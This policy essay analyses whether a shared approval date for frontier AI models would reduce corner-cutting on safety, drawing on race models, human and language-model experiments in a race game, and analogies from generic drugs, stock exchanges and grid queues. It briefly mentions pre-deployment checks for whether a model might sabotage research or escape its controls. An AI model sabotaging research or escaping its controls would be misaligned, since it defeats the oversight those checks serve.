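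The post removes the cliff by giving each player a probability of winning that changes gradually with its spending. A player should then move resources from safety to capability only if:

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − αβ

Here α is the value the player places on a rival's safe AI relative to its own, and β is the rival's chance of building a safe AI relative to the player's. If α is 0.8 and both players are equally careful, the right-hand side is 0.2. Raising the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent is then worthwhile only if the chance of a safe AI falls by no more than about 2 per cent, such as from 90 to 88 per cent. If, with the same α, the rival has an 80 per cent chance of building a safe AI and the player has only 60 per cent, αβ is greater than 1 and the player should put more into safety.

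A commenter corrected a mistake in the post's calculation for a reckless rival, and the author accepted the correction. In the corrected version, a player that doesn't mind who succeeds should put more into capability only if its own chance of winning is below 25 per cent. This holds however reckless the rival is, but it depends on simple assumptions about how spending affects safety and speed.

These results are more reassuring about developers that care how AI turns out than about companies that care only about sales. For a company that gains nothing from a rival's success, α is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. It benefits from cutting corners whenever that raises its chance of winning by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance that its AI is safe. This is much the same calculation as in the worked example, where a rise in the model's value has to outweigh a lower chance of passing.

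One commenter on the post thought the main problem was the rewards for marginally stronger AI. A developer has to show something profitable before it can pay for a large research team. The commenter suggested modelling this as a game with hundreds of rounds, in which players receive resources in proportion to what they have invested in capability. The game would not need to include a cliff. A shared deadline would reduce the number of rounds, perhaps to one a year, but sales from one group of models would still help pay for the next.

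Whether companies should know about each other's progress also depends on how much reward a small lead brings. Another commenter, who had summarised the post for a newsletter, argued that real developers are uncertain who will win and can earn a lot without being first, so sharing information is probably harmless. Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden capabilities make restraint harder is a further reason for disclosure. The case against disclosure is stronger when a small lead brings a very large reward, because a leader that knows a rival is close will take more risks to stay ahead. Hill and Stein's study of scooped papers showed that being first in science does not bring such a large extra reward. The AI market may be similar, but a small lead would be worth more if customers always switched to the highest-scoring model.

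### An experiment with a common end

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play an online game in which both competitors stop at the same moment and whoever is further ahead wins. This is closer to a shared deadline than a race to a finish line is, although the players did not know when the game would end.

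Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. An Unsafe move also earned more in each round. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for a Safe move, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6.

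Playing Unsafe put the winner at risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. Domingos and Han calculated this risk by multiplying the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent cap, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who came second faced no such risk.

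Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected that people would play Safe more often with the 90 per cent cap than with the 60 per cent cap, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. In the main analysis of 338 participants, which covers the second round onwards, people played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both caps. Their choice in a gambling task before the game did not predict how they played.

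Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent cap after seeing that earlier participants were not behaving as the theory predicted. Participants under the cap played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This differed significantly from the other groups in a simple comparison, but the groups had played at different times and had different mixes of nationalities. The cap had no significant effect in the regressions, which controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

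The other findings are exploratory, and because Domingos and Han looked for them after the planned tests had failed, they are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main regressions, the odds were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high. In another analysis, which allowed each pair its own baseline, they were only about 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so part of the pattern may come from lasting differences between pairs.

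The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, those further behind were more likely to play Unsafe next. This association was barely significant when the regression included the participant's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). After a participant had played Unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play, possibly because people who often play Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The result is a reason to investigate whether companies that fall behind take more risks, but it is too fragile to establish that they do.

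The experiment also cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, and some may have played Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round. A comparison with people playing alone, or for a prize that both players could win, would help separate these motives.

The prize also has the kind of cliff that the LessWrong post criticises. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90 per cent and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same will tie and earn 59 units. Playing Unsafe once raises the expected payoff to about 99 units, because it wins the game by half a step unless there is a setback, which has a 10 per cent chance. With such a large reward for a slight lead, it is unsurprising that a shared end point did not stop people from taking risks. Companies whose customers divide more evenly between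 good models would have less reason to take them.

### The same game played by language models

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compared seven language models playing the game with the people in the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

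Some models responded much more strongly to the risk than people did. Gemini-3-Flash always played Unsafe with a cap of 10 per cent, but only 54 per cent of the time with a cap of 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. GPT-5-nano rarely played Unsafe at any cap.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Each combination of model, risk cap and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payments and the length of the instructions. The results therefore do little to settle economists' disagreement about whether more developers make a race more dangerous.

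Instructions had a far larger effect than competition in these games. Pham and colleagues told the models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, and Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. They warn against treating this as a sign that a model has stable preferences of its own.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The group gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37 per cent of those that asked it to work out the current state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payments. When the researchers showed it the correct arithmetic for each move, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These results are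 more useful to people who test AI agents than to anyone trying to predict what an AI company would do. Pham and colleagues reproduced the original regression results almost exactly, which makes a calculation error unlikely, but they used the same human data, so this was not a second test of the findings.

### Races compared with tournaments

Neither version of the game includes a group that competes to finish first, so neither can show what changes when competitors share a deadline instead. Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier field experiment on a crowdsourcing platform, where organisations offer prizes for solving problems. *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field* distinguishes a race, a competition to be first, from a tournament, a competition to be best. The experiment compared the effort, quality and variety of the work in a race, a tournament,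 and a tournament with a quality requirement.

The third arrangement is the closest to a shared deadline with an evaluation, because entrants compete to be best but also have to meet a minimum standard. The conference programme includes only an abstract, which gives no results. According to the abstract, economic theory predicts that a tournament should do at least as well as a race if the organiser cares more about quality than speed, but that a race may waste less effort because fewer people do work that wins nothing.

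A better result in such a tournament would not necessarily mean safer AI. The organiser of a software contest can score whatever it values, and competitors will work on that. Customers choosing an AI model cannot reward companies for avoiding rare dangerous faults, because they do not see those faults. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to make a model safer than it must be to pass the evaluation, unless the evaluation measures safety well beyond the minimum and gives them some reward for it.

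In a related study that included only tournaments, three of the four researchers (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined how people of different ability respond to more competition. Most performed worse, while the most skilled performed better, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. If frontier developers resemble the most skilled contestants, having more of them compete for the same approval date could make them work harder on performance. The study did not measure safety, so it cannot show whether that extra effort would come from new resources or from staff who would otherwise test the model.

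## What an early finish is still worth

Under Larks's plan, a company that finishes its model in January cannot sell it until 31 December. In the meantime it can still use the model for its own research and show investors what the model can do. Suppose that cutting corners brings these private benefits forward, and that having them sooner is worth E whether or not the model later passes its evaluation. Under a shared deadline, rushing then pays if:

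qV + E > pV

In the worked example, an approved model is worth $20 billion and careful work raises the chance of passing from 80 to 90 per cent, so rushing pays if E is above $2 billion. Under a first-come rule the company would rush even if E were zero, so the shared deadline changes its decision only if E is below $2 billion.

A weak test or an easy second attempt lowers this threshold. The table assumes that the skipped safety work would have taken two months.

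| | Advantage of careful work | Private benefit per month that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| **Test detects only half of unsafe models** | $1 billion | $500 million |
| **Failed model can return later, worth $15 billion** | $500 million | $250 million |

### Using the model inside the company

An existing model can help with much of the work of building a frontier model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge it and software to try it at scale, look for faults during training, and build the ideas that work into a main training run. With a better model they can write the software faster and run more experiments, so they find improvements sooner. Choi and colleagues count this feedback loop among the sources of first-mover advantage.

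A company can start using its new model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview in their own work before customers could, according to charts in the company's *When AI builds itself*.

Larks's plan requires approval before a company may sell a model, but it does not restrict internal use. A company that finishes on 31 January could give the model to its researchers the next day. They could not start a larger training run until the regulator raised the cap the following January, but they would have 11 months to work on the algorithms, data and software for it. The next group of models would also share an approval date, so the head start would improve the company's next model but would not let the company sell it earlier.

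### How much AI speeds up AI research

The companies' own figures show rapid growth in this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

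OpenAI reported in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

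None of these figures measures how much faster research is moving. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in progress. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Its engineers also now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

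By August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This estimate is more useful than the poll because it covers the company's research as a whole, but it is still the company's judgement of itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

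Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure capability with an index compiled by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

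They set the first term at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, counting each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency as one unit of progress. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by spreading the fourfold increase from Anthropic's poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 per cent per point, but they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold increase would give about 4 per cent. They stress that the data are poor and that the gain per point seems to be rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

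A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still give a company a reason to rush. The company has to compare its new model with the one its researchers already use, whereas the poll compared working with AI to working without it. Suppose the new model is five points better. At 4 to 9 per cent per point, research would go roughly 25 to 55 per cent faster, so two extra months of internal use would add the equivalent of two to five weeks of research. If the next model would also be worth $20 billion and have a 90 per cent chance of passing, that extra research would have to make it about 11 per cent more valuable to justify rushing. That seems a lot to expect from a few weeks of work, unless the competition is so close that a slightly better model attracts many more customers. A much stronger feedback loop would make an 11 per cent gain far easier to reach.

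### Announcing results before release

A developer can also gain attention from a model that nobody can buy. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested systems on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each solved five and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google on 21 July, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Only Google had officially entered. Euronews (2025) reported that the organisers confirmed Google's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own system and published the score before any official verification.

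The organisers had asked participating companies to wait before announcing their results. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* quotes a 20 July statement by Harmonic, another AI company, that the olympiad's board had asked participants to hold their results until 28 July. Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI's conduct, said the companies had agreed to this date at a meeting on 16 July, in an account reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that others remembered the requested delay as a week or ten days after the students' results.

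Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company had respected the board's original request to wait until independent experts had checked the results and the students had received their acclaim. It had then received permission to announce. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote. Willison quotes both statements. Brown also said that the organisers had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest that used Lean, a formal language for mathematical proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

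These accounts are compatible. The participants seem to have agreed to a later date, while OpenAI, which had not joined them, heard only the request about the ceremony. After OpenAI announced, Google brought its own announcement forward by a week, but Harmonic planned to wait until 28 July. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so its two-day lead brought it publicity but not earlier sales. The episode does not show that OpenAI or Google skipped safety work.

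Larks's plan sets no date for announcements. A company could publish impressive results in February, while its rivals were still training, and start winning over customers who could not buy anything until the end of December. A regulator could also set a common date for announcements, but the olympiad suggests that one company outside the arrangement could break it. People might give early claims less weight if they expected the regulator's own results later. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, declined to comment on self-reported olympiad scores from companies that had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

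### Impressing investors

Publicity is worth more to a company that needs outside money. Cunningham and colleagues observe that investors' expectations finance AI developers' budgets more than current revenue does. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In November it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, more than ten times its annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, 2026).

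At this scale, making a slightly better impression on investors can be worth billions. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 and eventually charged $83. It sold 956 million shares itself (Anthropic, 2026), so the extra $5 above the top of that range brought in about $4.8 billion, more than twice the $2 billion that makes rushing worthwhile in the example. No evidence connects the higher price to an unreleased model, and Anthropic had put a new product on sale nine days earlier. But under a common calendar, a company selling shares in November would have to wait until the end of December to sell its newest model. It would have a strong reason to finish the model in time to describe it to investors, even if it had not completed the safety work.

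Companies do not always put investors first. OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026, but Altman said it delayed the sale to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). This is the company's own explanation, and falling confidence in AI shares may have made waiting easier. Anthropic postponed its next training run in the same month as its share sale, so it was willing to give up some speed just after raising billions of dollars from new investors.

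### Improvements outside the rule

Larks's plan caps the size of a training run, so a company could still benefit from finishing early in several ways. One is to learn how to get better answers from the same model by using more computing power each time it runs. In the olympiad, Google gave its model extra thinking time and let it explore several solutions at once. Brown said that OpenAI's system thought for hours, whereas its earlier o1 model had thought for seconds. A company that finished its model in January would have longer to develop such methods than one that finished in June.

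The company could also keep training its model after submitting it. If approval covered later versions, the company could spend July to December improving the model and start selling the improved version on the approval date without further evaluation. If approval covered only the version that the regulator tested, each update would be a new submission. Updates submitted after 30 June would then fall under the first-come rule, so companies would again gain from submitting quickly.

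Smaller models offer a third route, since anyone may train models two to three generations back without oversight. Suppose the cap on computing power triples each year, so that a model two generations back uses a ninth as much as the largest ones. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithms have also been getting about three times more efficient each year. With current algorithms, the smaller model could be about as capable as the largest model of a year earlier. They warn that recent algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones, so the smaller model is probably more than a year behind. Even so, a company could use its unapproved model to find better training methods, apply them to a smaller one and sell that immediately.

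OpenAI saw how easily computing power moves between projects when it restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures cover only some of OpenAI's training work over a short period, and OpenAI interprets them cautiously, but they suggest that restricting one model does not leave the hardware idle for long.

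### Rivals outside the scheme

Customers may not wait until December if they can get something similar elsewhere, most likely an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can run and modify it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier. Larks's regulator would take six months to evaluate the group. On a simple comparison, an open model could catch up with a 30 June submission by the end of October, two months before the submitted model could go on sale.

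This comparison probably exaggerates the danger. Outsiders can measure the lag only from public releases, and developers of open models may learn from the products they are trying to match. If the regulator held those products back, the four months might not start until 31 December. The lag also varies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best closed model 3.3 per cent ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. In September, Artificial Analysis, which rates AI models, gave the two leading closed models 53 points and the third-strongest open model 42.

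An open model that matches a score may still not win customers, because businesses may pay for reliability or support that a downloaded model does not provide. The regulator could also require approval for an open model above the size cap before American companies used it, although it would struggle to stop people from downloading one.

Even with a rival outside the group, every company in it would still have to wait for the same approval date, so the reward for finishing early would not return. But the rival would reduce what those companies earned after that date, as unregulated markets would, so a smaller private benefit would be enough to make rushing worthwhile. The companies would also have a good argument for asking the regulator to shorten its evaluation.

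### Finishing early without cutting corners

A company may finish early because it has better researchers or more computing power, and it can then use the model internally without having skipped any safety work. The private benefit encourages skipping safety work only when that work delays the benefit. Suppose a model works by the end of January and needs three more months of safety work before submission. If researchers can use the model during those months, a careful company gets the same internal benefit as one that skips the work. E is then no longer a reason to rush, and the careful company keeps its $2 billion advantage.

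The conflict arises over work that must come before internal use, such as checking whether the model might sabotage research or escape its controls. If all three months of safety work had to come first, and each month of internal use was worth $700 million, waiting would cost $2.1 billion and the company would rush. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait would cost about $320 million at the same rate. A regulator could impose such a wait on every company, but a shared sales deadline would not enforce it.

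A developer that finishes early could also use the months before the cut-off date for repairs and further tests, and its model could help with both. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

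Companies that finish early may spend most of the spare time on something other than safety. The Business Times reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety, and about 12 per cent of the part used by AI-driven research. These figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If a company divided five spare months in the same way, safety would get the equivalent of nine to 18 days of its research computing.

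## What common dates have done in other fields

No country is known to have adopted a shared deadline for AI. In the United States, though, registration order is no longer the only thing regulators use to rank generic drug makers and power plant builders, and economists have proposed a similar change for stock exchanges. These changes were prompted by problems other than safety, because drug companies were camping outside a government office, traders were competing over tiny gains in speed, and power plants were waiting years to connect to the grid. The cases therefore cannot show whether a company would use extra months to make its product safer. They are better evidence of when companies submit their work once a date matters more than a place in line, and of how this affects the people who review it.

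### Queues for generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of an existing drug, usually sold at a lower price. A company that wants to sell one while a patent still covers the original can tell the FDA that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe it. In 1984 Congress created a reward for such challenges. As *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (2016) explains, the first company to file one could receive 180 days during which the FDA would not approve any later challenger's version. This head start is valuable because generic prices fall as more manufacturers enter the market.

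For more than a decade the FDA gave the reward only to applicants whom the patent holder had sued and who had won the case. Three qualified between 1984 and 1998. After two court decisions in 1998, a company only had to be the first to submit a substantially complete application with a patent challenge. More than 60 applications had earned the 180 days by July 2003, according to FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003). (An ANDA is an application to sell a generic drug.)

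Companies that wanted to copy a drug often knew the first day they could file a challenge. For some new drugs, the FDA accepted challenges once four years of a five-year protected period had passed, so all of these companies could first file on the same day. Applicants or their representatives lined up and camped outside an FDA building for anywhere from one day to more than three weeks. The property's owners, worried about safety and liability, then banned lines before the filing date.

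The FDA responded by treating everyone who filed a substantially complete challenge on the first day as a first applicant, so all of them would share the 180 days. It saw "no public health reason" to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another. A lottery or a time stamp in the mail room would also have ended the camping, but the FDA considered both too random. It also wanted to avoid more disputes in which companies used video recordings to prove who had come first.

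Suppose the 180 days are worth $60 million to a company that has them to itself, but $15 million each to three companies that share them, because competition lowers the price.

| | One first applicant | Everyone on the first day shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Company files first on the opening day** | $60 million | $15 million |
| **Company files an hour later** | nothing | $15 million |
| **Company files the next day** | nothing | nothing |

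The new rule removes the reason to camp outside, but a company that would otherwise get nothing still has just as much reason to file on the first day. If it cannot finish a good application by then, it may send in a poor one. The FDA wrote its guidance before it could observe whether companies would do this, but it expected more same-day filings because several other protected periods were about to end.

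Two features of the rule discourage weak applications. An application must be substantially complete to count, and the FDA approves each one only when it is ready. The 180 days begin for all the first applicants as soon as one of them starts selling or a court rules against the patent. A company approved 60 days after a rival's first sale shares only the remaining 120 days, so mistakes that take a long time to correct are expensive.

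The FDA therefore gave these companies a common filing date without a common date of sale. If an AI regulator did the same, no company would gain by submitting a model in January instead of June, but each would want the regulator to finish reviewing its model first. Larks's plan removes that incentive too, because every model that passes goes on sale on 31 December.

The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. Generic manufacturers copy a product whose effects doctors already know, while evaluators of a frontier model look for dangers that may be new. Congress also created the 180-day reward, so the FDA could divide it. The reward for leading in AI comes from customers, who may all choose the same model even if five go on sale on the same day.

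Congress changed the generic-drug scheme substantially in 2003, but first applicants could still delay later ones. In a report on first generics approved between 2010 and June 2017, the FDA described patent settlements under which a company with exclusivity delayed selling its drug, which kept other generic versions off the market too. An AI regulator could avoid this by never making one company's approval depend on when another starts selling.

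### Tiny leads on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares, is offering some at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.05. The first trader to accept the old offer gains five cents a share, unless the market maker cancels it first. Everyone sees the news at almost the same moment, so a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who gets the money. Each firm therefore has reason to buy faster equipment, but it loses its lead when its rivals do the same.

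Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this contest on the design of the market. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A faster trader benefits from its speed only if the news comes so late in the interval that its own order reaches the auction and its rival's does not. If the lead is d, the interval is T, and news is equally likely at any moment:

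Chance that the lead matters = d/T

A lead of one ten-thousandth of a second would matter every time under continuous trading, but only one time in a thousand if trades are batched every tenth of a second.

In the other 999 cases, both traders' orders reach the same auction. Neither can get the shares by being early, so each has to offer a better price, and the winner keeps little of the five cents. The market maker also has more time to cancel its old offer. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes this as a shift from competing on speed to competing on price. According to the slides, faster trading had not eliminated these opportunities from continuous markets, so the race had no natural end.

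The formula is less encouraging for AI because the leads are much longer relative to the interval. A company that is one month ahead on a yearly calendar has a lead of one twelfth of the interval, and missing a group could cost it far more than five cents a share. Suppose companies finish their models at random times of the year and a model that misses the cut-off waits for the next group. A company that finishes a month sooner has a one in 12 chance of catching an earlier group and releasing a year sooner, but otherwise gains nothing. On average, its release comes one month sooner, the same as under a first-come rule.

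A common date still helps if much of the reward comes from being first, however short the lead. In the trading example, the first trader gets the five cents whether it is ahead by a second or a millionth of a second, so a lead is worth less if it matters less often. If an AI company's reward instead grew in proportion to its lead, grouping models at random would only replace a small, certain gain with a large, unlikely one. Larks's plan does better because companies start training together in January and have six months to finish, and late models need not wait for the next group. Extra speed therefore matters mainly to a company close to the cut-off.

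Few large exchanges have used batch auctions, so evidence from a real one is hard to get. Taiwan's exchange used them until 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that after the change, the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a commercial interest in how exchanges work.

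Academic studies of the switch conflict with this account and with each other. One compared Taiwan with a control group and found that continuous trading raised costs, reduced the number of shares on display and exposed market makers to more losses from old offers. Another, which also covered Taiwan's earlier moves from auctions every 25 seconds to every five, found that faster matching improved trading. The exchange made its final switch during the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. Taiwan's auctions were also 50 times as far apart as those in the example from Budish and colleagues.

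Even a clear answer about trading costs would be weak evidence about safety, because an AI company that no longer needs to be first has unfinished tests to go back to, and a trader does not.

### Grouped studies for power plants

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, the operator of the transmission lines has to work out whether the lines can carry its electricity and what upgrades they would need. Operators traditionally studied requests one by one as they came in. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates these operators, says in its *Explainer Interconnection Final Rule* that this worked well when there were fewer projects. By the end of 2022, more than 10,000 requests were waiting, for over 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor). Operators finished 2,179 studies that year, 68 per cent of them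 late.

The old rule encouraged developers to join the line before they were ready, because they could hold a place for a project they might never build. If they later withdrew, the operator might have to redo its studies of the projects behind them. A first-come rule for AI could similarly give companies a reason to submit an unfinished model to hold an early place.

In July 2023 FERC issued Order No. 2023, which requires operators to study requests in groups. An operator has 150 days for the first study of a group, and it divides the cost of upgrades according to how much each project contributes to the need for them. FERC calls the new approach "first-ready, first-served", because it also raised the price of applying. Developers now have to:

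- pay a study deposit based on the size of the project
- show that they have rights to 90 per cent of the site when they apply, and to all of it when they agree to the later, more detailed study
- pay a further deposit at the start of each stage
- pay a penalty if their withdrawal has a material effect on the cost or timing of other projects.

The backlog has since fallen by about a fifth, from about 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to just over 2,060 at the end of 2025, according to *DC Circuit upholds interconnection reforms of FERC Order No. 2023*, the law firm White & Case's account of a July 2026 ruling in FERC's favour. This only returns the backlog to roughly its size when FERC was writing the order. Zhang and Talley (2026), in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, count 4,061 projects withdrawn in 2025 and attribute much of this to the higher deposits and the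 rules on land.

Not every withdrawal shows that the reform worked. New York's queue shrank from 136 gigawatts in 2024 to 26 in 2026, but S&P Global (2026) attributes much of the fall in wind power to cutbacks in offshore projects. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that most withdrawals in a May 2026 wave were administrative. The wave included 353 old requests to PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM had told all of these developers to reapply under the new rules, so some of the projects may have returned under another number.

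FERC introduced grouping together with readiness requirements, so it is hard to separate their effects. People who track the queues mostly credit the readiness requirements. This is a reason not to expect too much from a shared date alone in AI. A regulator that treated all June submissions as simultaneous but asked for little proof of readiness would be copying the part of the reform with weaker evidence behind it.

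Grouping also causes a problem on the grid that it would not cause in AI. Power plants share the same lines, so one plant's departure can change which upgrades the others need. *Cycle Schedule Update* (Lambert, 2026), a presentation to PJM's applicants, describes a group in which 130 requests reached the final phase of study, 87 remained after the next decision point, and only 76 of those developers signed their agreements. PJM had to recalculate the results after each round of departures and finish the second recalculation before the next group could enter its own final phase. An AI regulator can judge each model separately, so one company's withdrawal would not undo the others' results.

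Order No. 2023 does not give power plants a common date for starting to sell electricity either, and some never start. PJM has signed agreements for 51 gigawatts of new generation, but state permits and equipment shortages have slowed or stopped many of these projects.

### The rush before the cut-off

PJM has unusually good figures on when companies apply. It had six-month application windows even before its reform, although it still handled requests on a first-come basis. *Tariff Revisions Regarding Interconnection Deficiency Review Requirements* (Watson, 2021), a filing by one of PJM's lawyers, gives how many days were left in the window when each request arrived. The table shows the seven windows up to March 2021.

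| Window | Requests | In the last week | On the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 218 | 60 (28%) | 1 (less than 1%) |
| 2 | 255 | 115 (45%) | 1 (less than 1%) |
| 3 | 346 | 95 (27%) | 13 (4%) |
| 4 | 341 | 164 (48%) | 86 (25%) |
| 5 | 445 | 238 (53%) | 111 (25%) |
| 6 | 563 | 340 (60%) | 247 (44%) |
| 7 (newest) | 691 | 365 (53%) | 289 (42%) |

PJM attributed the growth in requests partly to the extension of tax credits for renewable energy. This may explain why the total tripled, but not why developers increasingly left their requests to the last day.

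The rush was even more concentrated in the first full group under the new rules, which closed on 27 April 2026. Four weeks earlier, PJM's new application system held 23 submissions. By 21 April it had 48 from generators (Militello, 2026, *Cycle Schedule Update*). The final number, reported in June, was 811 (Krizenoskas, 2026, *Cycle Schedule Update*), so about 94 per cent arrived in the last six days. PJM had taken almost no new requests since 2022, which probably increased the total, and some developers had to move older applications into the new system, but neither explains why so many waited until the final week.

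They probably waited because they had little to gain by applying sooner. A developer that waited could keep its deposit for longer, negotiate for land and improve its design without falling behind anyone else in the group. This supports Larks's main claim, because companies do seem to stop hurrying when submitting earlier brings no advantage. In AI, many models arriving on 30 June would not be a bad sign in itself. It could mean that companies had used all the time available, but it would not show that they had spent it on safety.

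Generic-drug makers had the opposite incentive. They filed on the first permitted day because anyone who filed a day later lost the whole reward. Larks's plan has both opening dates and deadlines. The cap on training runs rises on 1 January, and a company that starts training in February has a month less before the cut-off. It would therefore have reason to start on 1 January, even if it had not finished planning how to keep the training run safe. In June, a company running late would have reason to submit whatever it had.

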